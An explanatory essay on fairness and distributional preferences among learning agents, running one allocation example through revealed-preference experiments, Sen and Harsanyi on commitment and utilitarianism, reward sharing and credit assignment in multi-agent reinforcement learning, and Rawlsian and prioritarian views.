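# Fairness and moral preference in the distribution of resources among learning agents

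## What it is for an agent to prefer one distribution to another

Fair distribution concerns how to divide something that several parties want, such as money, food, network bandwidth or time on a machine. Economists and moral philosophers have long argued about it. Computer scientists took it up more recently, because they now build agents that learn from experience and whose choices affect who gets what. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, date the study of fairness in such agents to 2017.

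An allocation is a list of what each agent gets. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, draw on a common stock that can be divided in only four ways. Allocation 1 is (12, 6, 1), which gives 12 units to A, 6 to B and 1 to C. Allocation 2 is (8, 6, 3), allocation 3 is (5, 5, 4) and allocation 4 is (3, 3, 3). The totals differ because the more equal divisions waste part of the stock. If each agent cares only about its own share, A wants allocation 1, C wants allocation 3, and B is indifferent between 1 and 2. An agent with a distributional preference ranks the whole lists, so B might care strongly whether A gets 12 or 8, even though B gets 6 either way.

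### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with three cells, where each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent collects a reward of 1 on entering the last cell. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the best policy is to keep walking right, and its expected return is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the cell farthest from the reward. The second return is lower only because the same reward arrives later.

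Several such agents in one environment make up a Markov game. Each has its own actions and its own reward, but the next state and everybody's rewards depend on what all of them do. Two robots that share a charging station are an example. In the notation of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified, agent i's expected return is

J_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ],

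where r_i(t) is agent i's reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. There is one such number for each agent, and nothing in the definition adds them up or weighs one against another. A single learner has one quantity to maximize. A Markov game yields a list of quantities, which is to say an allocation.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if all do so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, two agents who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) separates two motives for defecting in such games, greed (5 is more than 3) and fear (1 is more than 0). It also requires that agents get more from steady cooperation than from taking turns exploiting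 each other, which is true here because two rounds of 3 add up to more than a 5 and a 0.

A sequential social dilemma spreads the same conflict over time. In a fishery, each catch brings an immediate reward, but the depletion comes later. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), agents that learn only from their own returns in these settings often end up acting greedily and defecting on each other unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives.

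### Payoff, objective and preference

Researchers often use the word "reward" for both an agent's payoff and its training objective, and they tend to confuse these with a third thing, its revealed preference. An agent's payoff is what it gets, such as A's 8 units under allocation 2. Its training objective is the number that training is meant to increase. Its revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer can infer from its choices.

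In the simplest designs the payoff is the objective, but a designer can use something else. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) starts from a game in which every player has its own reward, then rescales the payoffs with a proportional-fairness function. If A learned this way, its payoff under allocation 2 would still be 8 units, but its objective would also depend on B's 6 and C's 3.

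An agent's training objective does not determine what it prefers, either. Suppose A was trained only on its own return, in an environment where B retaliated against anyone who took 12 units. A would learn to choose allocation 2 over allocation 1, and an observer might call it fair-minded. But if B stopped retaliating and A kept learning, A would take the 12 units. Conversely, an agent trained on the sum of everyone's payoffs may still neglect C if C seldom appeared during training. Finding out what an agent prefers therefore requires looking at its choices in situations where strategy cannot explain them.

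### When choices reveal a preference

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts two economic theories of preference. Classical utility theory starts with preference and uses it to explain choice, whereas revealed-preference theory starts with choice and treats the preference ordering as only a formal representation of it. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) complained that the revealed-preference method is too easy. The theorist sees you choose x over y, declares that you prefer x, and then defines your utility as a number that is higher for x. By this definition, both egoists and altruists maximize their own utility as long as they are consistent.

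A single choice is weak evidence that an agent prefers one distribution to another. An agent with such a preference should rank distributions consistently across many choices. It should give something up to get the distribution it prefers when the sacrifice is small enough, and be less willing to do so as the sacrifice grows. Its ranking should also stay the same when the options are reworded.

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether 176 economics students gave consistently and how the price of giving affected their choices. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous other student, who had no say, so fear of refusal could not explain a gift. The value of a token varied between problems. In one problem the student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept and 1 point if passed on. In another the values were reversed. Giving the other student a point therefore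 cost three of one's own in the first problem and a third of a point in the second. Most of the students solved eight problems, and the last group solved eleven. The experimenters then picked one problem at random and paid out its results at ten cents a point.

The axiom in the title is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. An agent that chooses X when it could have afforded Y is taken to rank X at least as high as Y, and a chain of such choices can establish the same ranking indirectly. Under GARP, an agent with this ranking never chooses Y when it could have afforded X with some of its budget left over.

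A hypothetical student with 40 tokens in each of two problems violates GARP. In the first problem she passes 35 tokens, which leaves her with 15 points and the other student with 35. In the second, where a passed token yields more points than a kept one, she passes only 5, which leaves her with 35 points and the other student with 15. In each problem, she could have reached the other problem's result with about 27 of her 40 tokens. She has therefore ranked (15, 35) above (35, 15) and also the reverse, and no ranking on which more is better can produce both choices. Conversely, with budgets of this kind, if a person's choices obey GARP, some well-behaved utility function accounts for all of them.

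Of the 176 students, 18 violated GARP or one of two related axioms. In 14 of those cases a tiny change in a choice would have removed the violation, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three as serious. To see how easy the test was to pass, they simulated 50,000 subjects who chose at random. Of these, 78.1 percent violated the axioms on the eight problems and 94.7 percent on the eleven. The students also responded to the price of giving. With 40 tokens, they passed 8.0 on average when giving the other person a point meant giving up three of their own, and 12.8 when it meant giving up a third of one. The other person got 8 points in the first case and about 38 in the second.

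People can choose consistently and still have very different views of how to divide the tokens. Forty of the students kept everything. Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, as if they were maximizing the smaller one. Eleven gave the tokens to whichever person got more points from them, as if they were maximizing the sum. The remaining 100 came close to one of these patterns without matching it exactly.

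A distributional preference can also be unkind. In their last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of the tokens (in one case, 10 for the chooser and 130 for the other person) and let the chooser set the value of every token between 0 and 10 cents. Eight of the 34 students set the value below 10 cents at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens, giving up some of their own earnings to reduce the other person's.

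There is less evidence on whether preferences are stable under redescription. Andreoni and Miller acknowledged that framing and the degree of anonymity affect how much people give, but left the matter to later work. When a token was worth the same to both people, their students gave away 23 percent. In two studies they cite, which used a double-blind procedure to make anonymity stricter, people gave 9.2 and 15 percent. The possible divisions of the money were similar, so something other than the money affected the choices.

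Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. In a well-known example from Sen, a guest who would happily take an apple from a full basket declines the last one, because taking the last apple is a different act. A fair test must therefore describe everything about an option that the agent might sensibly care about, and vary only what it should ignore, such as the order of the options or the names of the agents. If the ranking of (8, 6, 3) and (5, 5, 4) flips when A, B and C become X, Y and Z, the agent is responding to the wording. Researchers have since given language models tests of this sort.

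### Personal and impartial preferences

A preference can pass all these tests without being a moral preference, as the forty students who kept everything show. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi separated a person's "subjective" preferences from their "ethical" ones. A man may morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him and still prefer it, or even fight for it. Harsanyi called this regrettable but not illogical, because the two judgments belong to different rankings. To find his ethical ranking, the man must judge as though he had an equal chance of being in anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as their income.

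An agent's preference between allocations is personal if it depends on which share is the agent's own, and impartial if it stays the same when the agents swap places. For example, (12, 6, 1) and (1, 6, 12) contain the same shares in a different order, so agent A has no reason to favour either if its preference is impartial.

Personal does not mean selfish, however. Harsanyi counted a good deal of concern for other people among the subjective preferences, and the giving experiments bear this out. Andreoni and Miller fitted their less clear-cut students with the function

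U = [ a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ ]^(1/ρ),

where s is one's own payoff, o is the other person's, and ρ governs how readily the chooser trades one for the other. Swapping the two people leaves U unchanged only if a is exactly one half. The estimates of a for three groups of students were 0.76, 0.65 and 0.58. Even the group closest to maximizing the sum leaned towards themselves. The 36 students who exactly equalized the payoffs or followed the sum, about one in five, are the only ones whose choices fit a fully impartial ranking.

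### Commitment

An agent with two rankings has to decide which one to act on. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out, in a discussion of Sen's essay, that Harsanyi's construction gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves. For example, a person who enjoys meat may wish they preferred vegetables, and may order the vegetables because of that wish.

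Sen also argued, more radically, that some moral conduct may not express a preference at all. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is what Sen called sympathy, and you benefit when the torture stops. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment. Commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and much of economic theory assumes that there is no such wedge. The committed person need not end up worse off, though, because commitment requires only that her expected welfare is not her reason for acting. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, reads Sen as saying that this depends on whether she would have done the same had she expected it to serve her less well.

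The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that preferences are all-things-considered rankings. As Peter and Schmid (2005) summarize the reply in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, commitments help shape a person's ranking, so ordinary choice theory can accommodate them. If A takes 8 units instead of 12 because it would be wrong to leave C with 1, then A prefers allocation 2 in Hausman's sense.

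So far the dispute could be only about words, but it becomes substantive when someone uses past choices to predict new ones. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2024) studies people who pick the action that would have the best consequences if everyone else picked it too. Suppose A takes 8 units for this reason, because the stock would collapse if everyone took the maximum. An observer who infers that A values C's two extra units is mistaken, because A would still take 8 if this restraint no longer helped C.

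Designers of artificial agents have a similar choice. They can add C's payoff to A's reward, so that A is rewarded for helping C, which resembles sympathy. Or they can bar A from certain allocations whatever the return, which is closer to commitment. Hausman's broad sense of "preference" covers both designs and is more convenient for comparing agents by what they do. Its drawback is that two agents with identical records can behave differently as soon as fairness requires a larger sacrifice, because an agent of the first design will trade C's interest against its own and an agent of the second will not. Sen held that choices alone cannot settle which motive is at work in people, and that one must also use introspection and discussion. With an artificial agent one can at least look up the training objective, although A's dealings with the retaliating B show that this does not settle the question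 either.

### Conditions on a welfare function

A formula can often express an impartial distributional preference. A social welfare function W assigns each allocation a number, and allocations with higher numbers rank higher. Harsanyi credits the general idea to the economist Abram Bergson, who left the form of the function to each person's value judgments, so it may differ from person to person. Most writers on fairness accept three conditions that narrow the choice of function, and Reuel and Ma find versions of all three in work on reinforcement learning.

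The first condition is that W must rise with every Pareto improvement, which is a change that gives at least one agent more and no agent less. Without this condition, as Reuel and Ma note, giving everybody nothing could rank equal to giving everybody the same generous amount. The students who paid to reduce another person's earnings had preferences that violate this condition.

Anonymity is Harsanyi's impartiality written as an equation. It requires W to stay the same however the shares are rearranged among the agents, so W(8, 6, 3) = W(3, 8, 6).

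The Pigou-Dalton condition concerns transfers. Move some units from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, lose none on the way, and stop before the gap between them is as wide in the other direction. The result should rank higher. Taking one unit from A and giving it to C turns (8, 6, 3) into (7, 6, 4), which is therefore an improvement. There is also a weaker version, on which W must merely not fall. The difference matters, because the plain total passes only the weaker version: it is 17 before the transfer and 17 after it. (All of this presupposes that a unit means the same to A as to C, which is a contested matter in its own right.)

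The Pareto condition eliminates allocation 4, because allocation 3 gives every agent more, and allocation 2 gives A and B more while C keeps 3. None of the conditions ranks allocations 1, 2 and 3. In the move from 1 to 2, A gives up 4 units and C gains 2, so half of what A gives up is lost, and Pigou-Dalton covers only transfers without loss. A larger share is lost in the move from 2 to 3, where A and B together give up 4 units and C gains only 1. How much loss to accept for the sake of those who have least is a further moral judgment, and it differs from one formula to another.

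| Allocation | A | B | C | Total | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 72 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 3 | **144** |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | **4** | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 |

Allocation 1 has the highest total payoff, and allocation 2 has the highest Nash product, which is the product of all the agents' payoffs. Maximin, which ranks allocations only by the worst-off agent's payoff, selects allocation 3. Strict equality, which allows only equal shares, selects allocation 4 and so violates the Pareto condition.

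A single choice would not show which of these rules an agent follows, or whether it follows any. If A picks allocation 1, it may be maximizing the total or helping itself, and if C picks allocation 3, it may be following maximin or helping itself. The remedy is to let the same agent choose from each of the three positions. A selfish agent picks allocation 1 when it would receive the first share and allocation 3 when it would receive the last, whereas an agent that follows maximin picks allocation 3 every time.

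## The greatest total, with everyone counted equally

Utilitarians hold that the best distribution has the largest total well-being. Each agent's well-being counts equally, so a gain of 2 for C exactly makes up for a loss of 2 for A, however much each already has. If a unit of the stock does every agent the same amount of good, allocation 1 is the best of the four because its total, 19, is the largest.

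The classical utilitarians gave little argument for adding up each person's good. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Jeremy Bentham told his readers to "sum up the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency" of an act for each person it affects, but never explained why they should sum the numbers rather than combine them in some other way. John Stuart Mill wrote only that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness a good to all of them together. Harsanyi offered an argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

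### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It assumes that the individuals' rankings of prospects and society's ranking all obey expected utility theory, and that a Pareto condition links the individuals' rankings to society's.

A ranking obeys expected utility theory if it meets four conditions. It must cover every pair of prospects and be transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others must not change which of the two ranks higher. And no outcome may be so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Such a ranking yields a utility scale on which a prospect's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

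The Pareto condition here applies to prospects as well as to results. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi calling the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial".

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum of utilities from an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with 60 percent probability and a coconut otherwise. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, an apple then has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose a strawberry, measured the same way, has utility 0.5 for Bob. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The problem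 is where to place an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob on society's scale.

1. Toss a coin. In prospect X, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In prospect Y, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. X and Y are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good overall.
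2. Society's value for a prospect is the average over heads and tails, and two coconuts count as 0. So the apple and the strawberry together are worth as much as the apple alone (with a coconut for Bob) plus the strawberry alone (with a coconut for Ann).
3. Ann ranks the apple level with a 60 percent chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, the Pareto condition makes the apple alone worth 0.6 times w_A, where w_A is society's value for a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Likewise, the strawberry alone is worth 0.5 times w_B.

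The outcome is therefore worth 0.6·w_A + 0.5·w_B. For n people, social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = w_1·u_1 + … + w_n·u_n.

Step 1 is the most disputable. In X, Ann and Bob always fare alike, in that both get a fruit they like or neither does, whereas in Y one of them always misses out. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer X even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to, and Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled ground for rejecting the Pareto condition for prospects. (Other critics reject the expected-utility conditions for society, because these leave no value in a fair lottery.)

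*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to something close to a weighted sum. Differences in belief are a bigger problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, notes that the theorem fails if the individuals' preferences rest on subjective probabilities. Agents that have learned from different experience will often disagree about probabilities.

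### From a weighted sum to an equal one

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi's original version did not require them to be positive, because its Pareto condition applied only when everyone was indifferent between two prospects. The stronger condition used above rules out zero and negative weights, but it does not make the weights equal. The weights also depend on arbitrary units. If Ann's scale ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, her weight would be a hundredth as large and society's ranking would stay the same. The version of the theorem in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of a utility number is meaningful.

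Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close the gap with a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This is the anonymity condition applied to well-being, and it makes sense only if Ann's well-being can be compared with Bob's. If it can, then Ann at level 9 and Bob at level 4 is as good as the reverse, so a rise from 4 to 9 adds as much to social value for Ann as for Bob. Because this holds for any two levels, the same utility function can be used for Ann and Bob, with equal weights.

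Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the result is still not utilitarianism. The theorem concerns the sum of utilities, which are derived from rankings of gambles, while utilitarians add up well-being. Both measures put outcomes for a person in the same order, but they may differ on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with well-being of 5 each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with 0, but the equal pair has a total utility of 4.47 and the unequal pair only 3.16. Ranking outcomes by total utility would then favour the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism.

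Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act as a utilitarian while using terminology that disguised it. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks he was right anyway. She argues that words such as "well-being" had no settled unit of measurement before decision theory, and that the utilities in the theorem are one legitimate way to supply it. If she is right, Sen's complaint is about the meaning of a word.

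Anyone who believes that well-being already has a unit needs a further premise to get from the theorem to utilitarianism. This premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis, is that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. It implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has, which is hard to believe at first sight. So Sen is right that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism. But the theorem does imply that if caution about risks to one's own well-being is correct, so is the same degree of aversion to inequality between people, and that if such caution is not correct, only the total counts.

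### When the largest total means equal shares

A unit of food or money usually does more good to someone who has little than to someone who has a lot. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Suppose that x units give an agent √x of well-being. Moving one unit from an agent with 9 to an agent with 4 lowers the richer agent's well-being by 0.17 and raises the poorer agent's by 0.24, so the total rises. If 12 units can be divided among three agents without waste, (12, 0, 0) gives a total of 3.46, (6, 4, 2) gives 5.86 and (4, 4, 4) gives 6. The equal division gives the highest total, because whenever two agents hold different amounts, moving some from the richer to the poorer can raise the total.

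On the same assumption, allocation 2 beats allocation 1 by 7.01 to 6.91, and allocation 3 comes to only 6.47 because of the waste. A prioritarian who regards the units themselves as well-being, and takes their square roots for moral reasons, would get the same numbers. The utilitarian thinks A's twelfth unit does A little good, whereas the prioritarian thinks it does A as much good as any other unit but that this good matters less.

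Equal shares no longer give the greatest total when agents turn resources into well-being at different rates. Suppose that A gets 2√x from x units while B and C still get √x. The best division of 12 units is now (8, 2, 2), with a total of 8.49, against 8 for equal shares. A would be better off than the others even with equal shares, and maximizing the total widens that gap. Increasing returns can make the best division even more unequal. If a medicine works only as a full course, splitting one course among three patients cures nobody, and the total is highest when one patient gets all of it.

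In many experiments with learning agents, an apple is worth one point to whichever agent picks it, however many apples that agent already has, so maximising the total does not favour equal shares.

### Putting the sum into learning agents

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* calls the utilitarian objective the dominant approach to cooperation among learning agents. The simplest version gives every agent the same reward, the group's total. A more flexible version mixes an agent's own payoff with those of the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, write it as

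R′_i = s·R_i + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)]·(sum of the other agents' returns),

where R_i is agent i's return, n is the number of agents and s is the fraction of its own return that the agent keeps. An agent with s = 1 is selfish. With s = 1/n, every agent's objective is the total divided by n, which amounts to a shared reward.

Agent C's ranking changes as s falls. At s = 1, C puts allocation 3 first. At s = 1/2, allocations 1 and 2 are worth 5 each to C, and allocation 3 is worth 4.5. At s = 1/3, allocations 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6.33, 5.67 and 4.67, so C agrees with A that allocation 1 is best, although it gives C only 1 unit. Whether this leaves C worse off depends on whether the agents actually transfer their rewards. If they do, each ends up with 6.33 units, which is more than C would get directly from any of the four allocations. If the formula is only a training objective, C ends up with 1 unit,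 although its score is 6.33.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a two-agent version, (1 − α)·own reward + α·partner's reward. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In the basic experiment, hunting together gave each player a reward of 2, foraging gave 1 whatever the partner did, and hunting alone gave less than foraging, by an amount the researchers varied. If hunting alone gives −2, a selfish player hunts only if it estimates at least a 75 percent chance that its partner will hunt. For a player with α = 0.5, 37.5 percent is enough, because that player also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone.

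Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player in a stag hunt more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting stag. In their two-player matrix games, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Coordination was harder to improve in larger groups. When five agents formed a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial could greatly raise the chance that all of them hunted stag, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone was connected to everyone else. In a game where the result depended on whoever made the least effort, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents. Stag hunts involve no conflict over distribution, since both players like joint hunting best. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that in a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

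Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) later studied social dilemmas in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents with the function that Andreoni and Miller had fitted to their students' choices. This function adds a concern for equality to the weighted sum. The agents earned more in total than selfish agents and shared their earnings more equally.

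Willis and colleagues measured how much agents must care about others to reach the highest total in a dilemma. They trained seven agents selfishly and then lowered s in steps, with five training runs at each step. In Commons Harvest, where a patch that the agents pick bare never regrows, the average total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, and lowering s further did not raise it. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the average total was highest at s = 0.25. Rewards are fully shared at s = 0.14, so the agents could reach the highest total while still valuing their own reward at least twice as much as that of any one other agent. In one recorded run of Clean Up, an agent spent all its time cleaning, and its only reward was its share of what the others earned.

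All these formulas require an agent to know what the others receive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation among agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

### The lazy agent problem

An agent that receives a shared reward can see how the group did but not what its own action contributed. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named one result the "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. For example, suppose two learners in a football team are rewarded for the number of goals the team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. The team then does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves. This can happen without selfishness, because the player's only objective is the team's total. The reward signal also gets noisier as the team grows, since most of the reward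 then has nothing to do with any one agent.

One remedy is the difference reward, which is the group's total minus what the total would have been had the agent taken some default action. If the group gathers 17 units and would have gathered 16 with C idle, C's reward is 1. C's action does not affect the amount subtracted, so any action of C's that raises its reward also raises the total. Sunehag and colleagues note that computing the amount subtracted requires knowledge of the whole system. They instead trained a network to split the team's expected return into a sum of parts, each depending only on what one agent has observed and done. Training needs only the shared reward, and afterwards each agent uses its own part to choose actions. In two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than training the agents separately on the shared reward or using one controller for both.

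Lazy agents have reappeared in teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planner and a reasoner that take turns solving mathematics problems and share one reward for the final answer. With training, the reasoner contributed less and less, often returning blanks or copying the planner, and the pair's score on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This happened partly because the training formula divided the learning signal by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges in which one partner did little. Correcting the formula was not enough, so Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for a step's influence, which they measured by hiding the step from the model and seeing how much the probability of the next output changed. With these changes, and a reward for discarding bad work and restarting,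 the score rose to 78.4.

Assigning this kind of credit to language models takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that simple estimates of what would have happened without an agent need too much computation when outputs are long, and mostly reuses outputs that training has already generated. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) leaves open whether methods that average an agent's contribution over many possible teams can work with a hundred agents or more. Leaving agents some self-interest may take less computation. In both of the games described above, Willis and colleagues got better results at the highest sufficient value of s than with a fully shared reward, and they suggest that the stronger individual signal may be the reason.

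### The objection to allocation 1

These remedies help agents raise the total, but critics object to making the total the goal. Allocation 1 has the highest total even though A gets 12 units and C gets 1. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* gives the example of a healthy person who, on a strict utilitarian calculation, might have to donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

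A utilitarian can reply that the example misleads because people imagine the units as food or money, and the last few units of either would add little to A's well-being. If well-being is the square root of the units, allocation 2 gives the greater total well-being. But if the units already measure well-being, the utilitarian has to defend allocation 1.

Harsanyi's premises provide a defence. Suppose the agents draw lots for the three shares. Each can expect 6.33 units of well-being from allocation 1 and 5.67 from allocation 2. By Bernoulli's hypothesis the draw for allocation 1 is better for every agent, and by the Pareto condition it is better overall. By impartiality it does not matter who ends up with which share, so allocation 1 is better than allocation 2 even without a draw. (Harsanyi's other argument, about a chooser who might turn out to be anyone, leads to the same place.)

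Someone who still prefers allocation 2 has to reject one of these steps. They can say that agents should be cautious with their own well-being, so the draw for allocation 1 may not be better for each of them. Or they can reject the Pareto condition for prospects, arguing that a chance of getting 12 doesn't compensate the agent who actually gets 1.

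## Priority for the worst-off

Anyone who thinks C has a stronger claim than A because C has less needs a rule for how much stronger it is. The philosopher John Rawls proposed one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as part of a theory about the institutions of a whole society.

Rawls's first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties. His second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. The inequalities must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). The second condition is the difference principle. Suppose four economic systems offer the same liberties and opportunities and lead to allocations 1 to 4. The difference principle selects the third system because its least advantaged member, C, has 4 units. A and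 B have more, but C would have only 3 under the strictly equal allocation 4.

Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, the main institutions that settle people's liberties and distribute opportunities and wealth. They do not cover choices such as which patient a doctor should treat first. Philosophers disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. Some include only those that can legally coerce people, which leaves out private companies, while others include any institution that affects people's lives deeply enough.

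### The priority view

The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a kind of priority that has no such restriction. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts from a case that the philosopher Thomas Nagel invented, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the handicapped child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The suburb would do the healthy child more good than the city would do the handicapped child, so a utilitarian chooses the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the handicapped child, although a large enough benefit to the healthy one could outweigh this.

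Parfit turned the thought into a general principle, the priority view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Like the prioritarian in the previous section, he takes the units to measure well-being itself. As a formula,

W = g(u_1) + g(u_2) + … + g(u_n),

where u_i is how well off agent i is and g is a function that keeps rising but ever more slowly. The shape of g determines the strength of the priority. If g is the square root, allocation 2 comes first, as in the previous section. If g(u) = −1/u², which flattens much faster, allocation 3 scores −0.143 and narrowly beats allocation 2 at −0.155. Parfit offers no way to calculate the right strength and says that we must use our judgement.

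The priority view is easy to confuse with valuing equality, since both favour giving to those who have less. Parfit distinguishes them by comparing the worse-off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, on the priority view, a benefit to C matters more because C has so little, and it would matter just as much if A did not have 12 units.

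In another of Parfit's examples, the two halves of the world do not know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the second state, even though the average is lower. A prioritarian may prefer it too, but only because the people at 100 are badly off, and would care about them just as much if the other half did not exist. The difference principle does not apply, because the two halves share no institutions. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must also accept that it would be in one way better if the people at 200 lost half of what they have (the levelling-down objection). Neither Rawls nor Parfit has to accept this.

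### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Rawls and Harsanyi both argued from an imagined choice behind a veil of ignorance, where people must agree on the rules of their society before they know their own place in it. In Rawls's version, according to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, they don't know their social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. Each cares only about their own interests, but none can choose rules that favour themselves.

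Harsanyi used the device before Rawls. His chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, picks the arrangement with the highest average, which is allocation 1. Rawls gives his choosers no probabilities. He argues that they should judge each arrangement by its worst position, as if they were sure to occupy it, which would lead them to choose allocation 3.

The same veil therefore leads to opposite ends of the list, depending on the decision rule. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked Rawls's rule with an everyday case. You live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to take a plane. The worst outcome is a poor job if you stay and death in a crash if you go. A person who judges options only by their worst outcome must take the New York job, however unlikely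 the crash and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning must never cross a street.

Rawls thought maximin suited unusual choices, in which people have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could not accept the worst results of the other options. He held that the choice behind the veil of ignorance meets all three conditions. Harsanyi replied that people's choices imply probabilities even if they never estimate them. Suppose someone offers you a choice between a bet paying $100 if a candidate wins an election and one paying $100 if the candidate loses. If you pick the first, you are treating a win as at least 50 percent likely. Similarly, people who follow maximin act as though they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

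The bet doesn't show as much as Harsanyi needed. A single choice between two bets always fits some probability, but a whole pattern of choices is guaranteed to fit one only if the chooser obeys the axioms of expected utility, and a follower of maximin rejects at least one of those axioms. Still, the New York case shows why someone who cares only about their own interests would want to keep them. Rawls's second condition is also hard to grant in general. If the choosers care little about getting 8 units instead of 5, the units are a poor measure of how well off people are.

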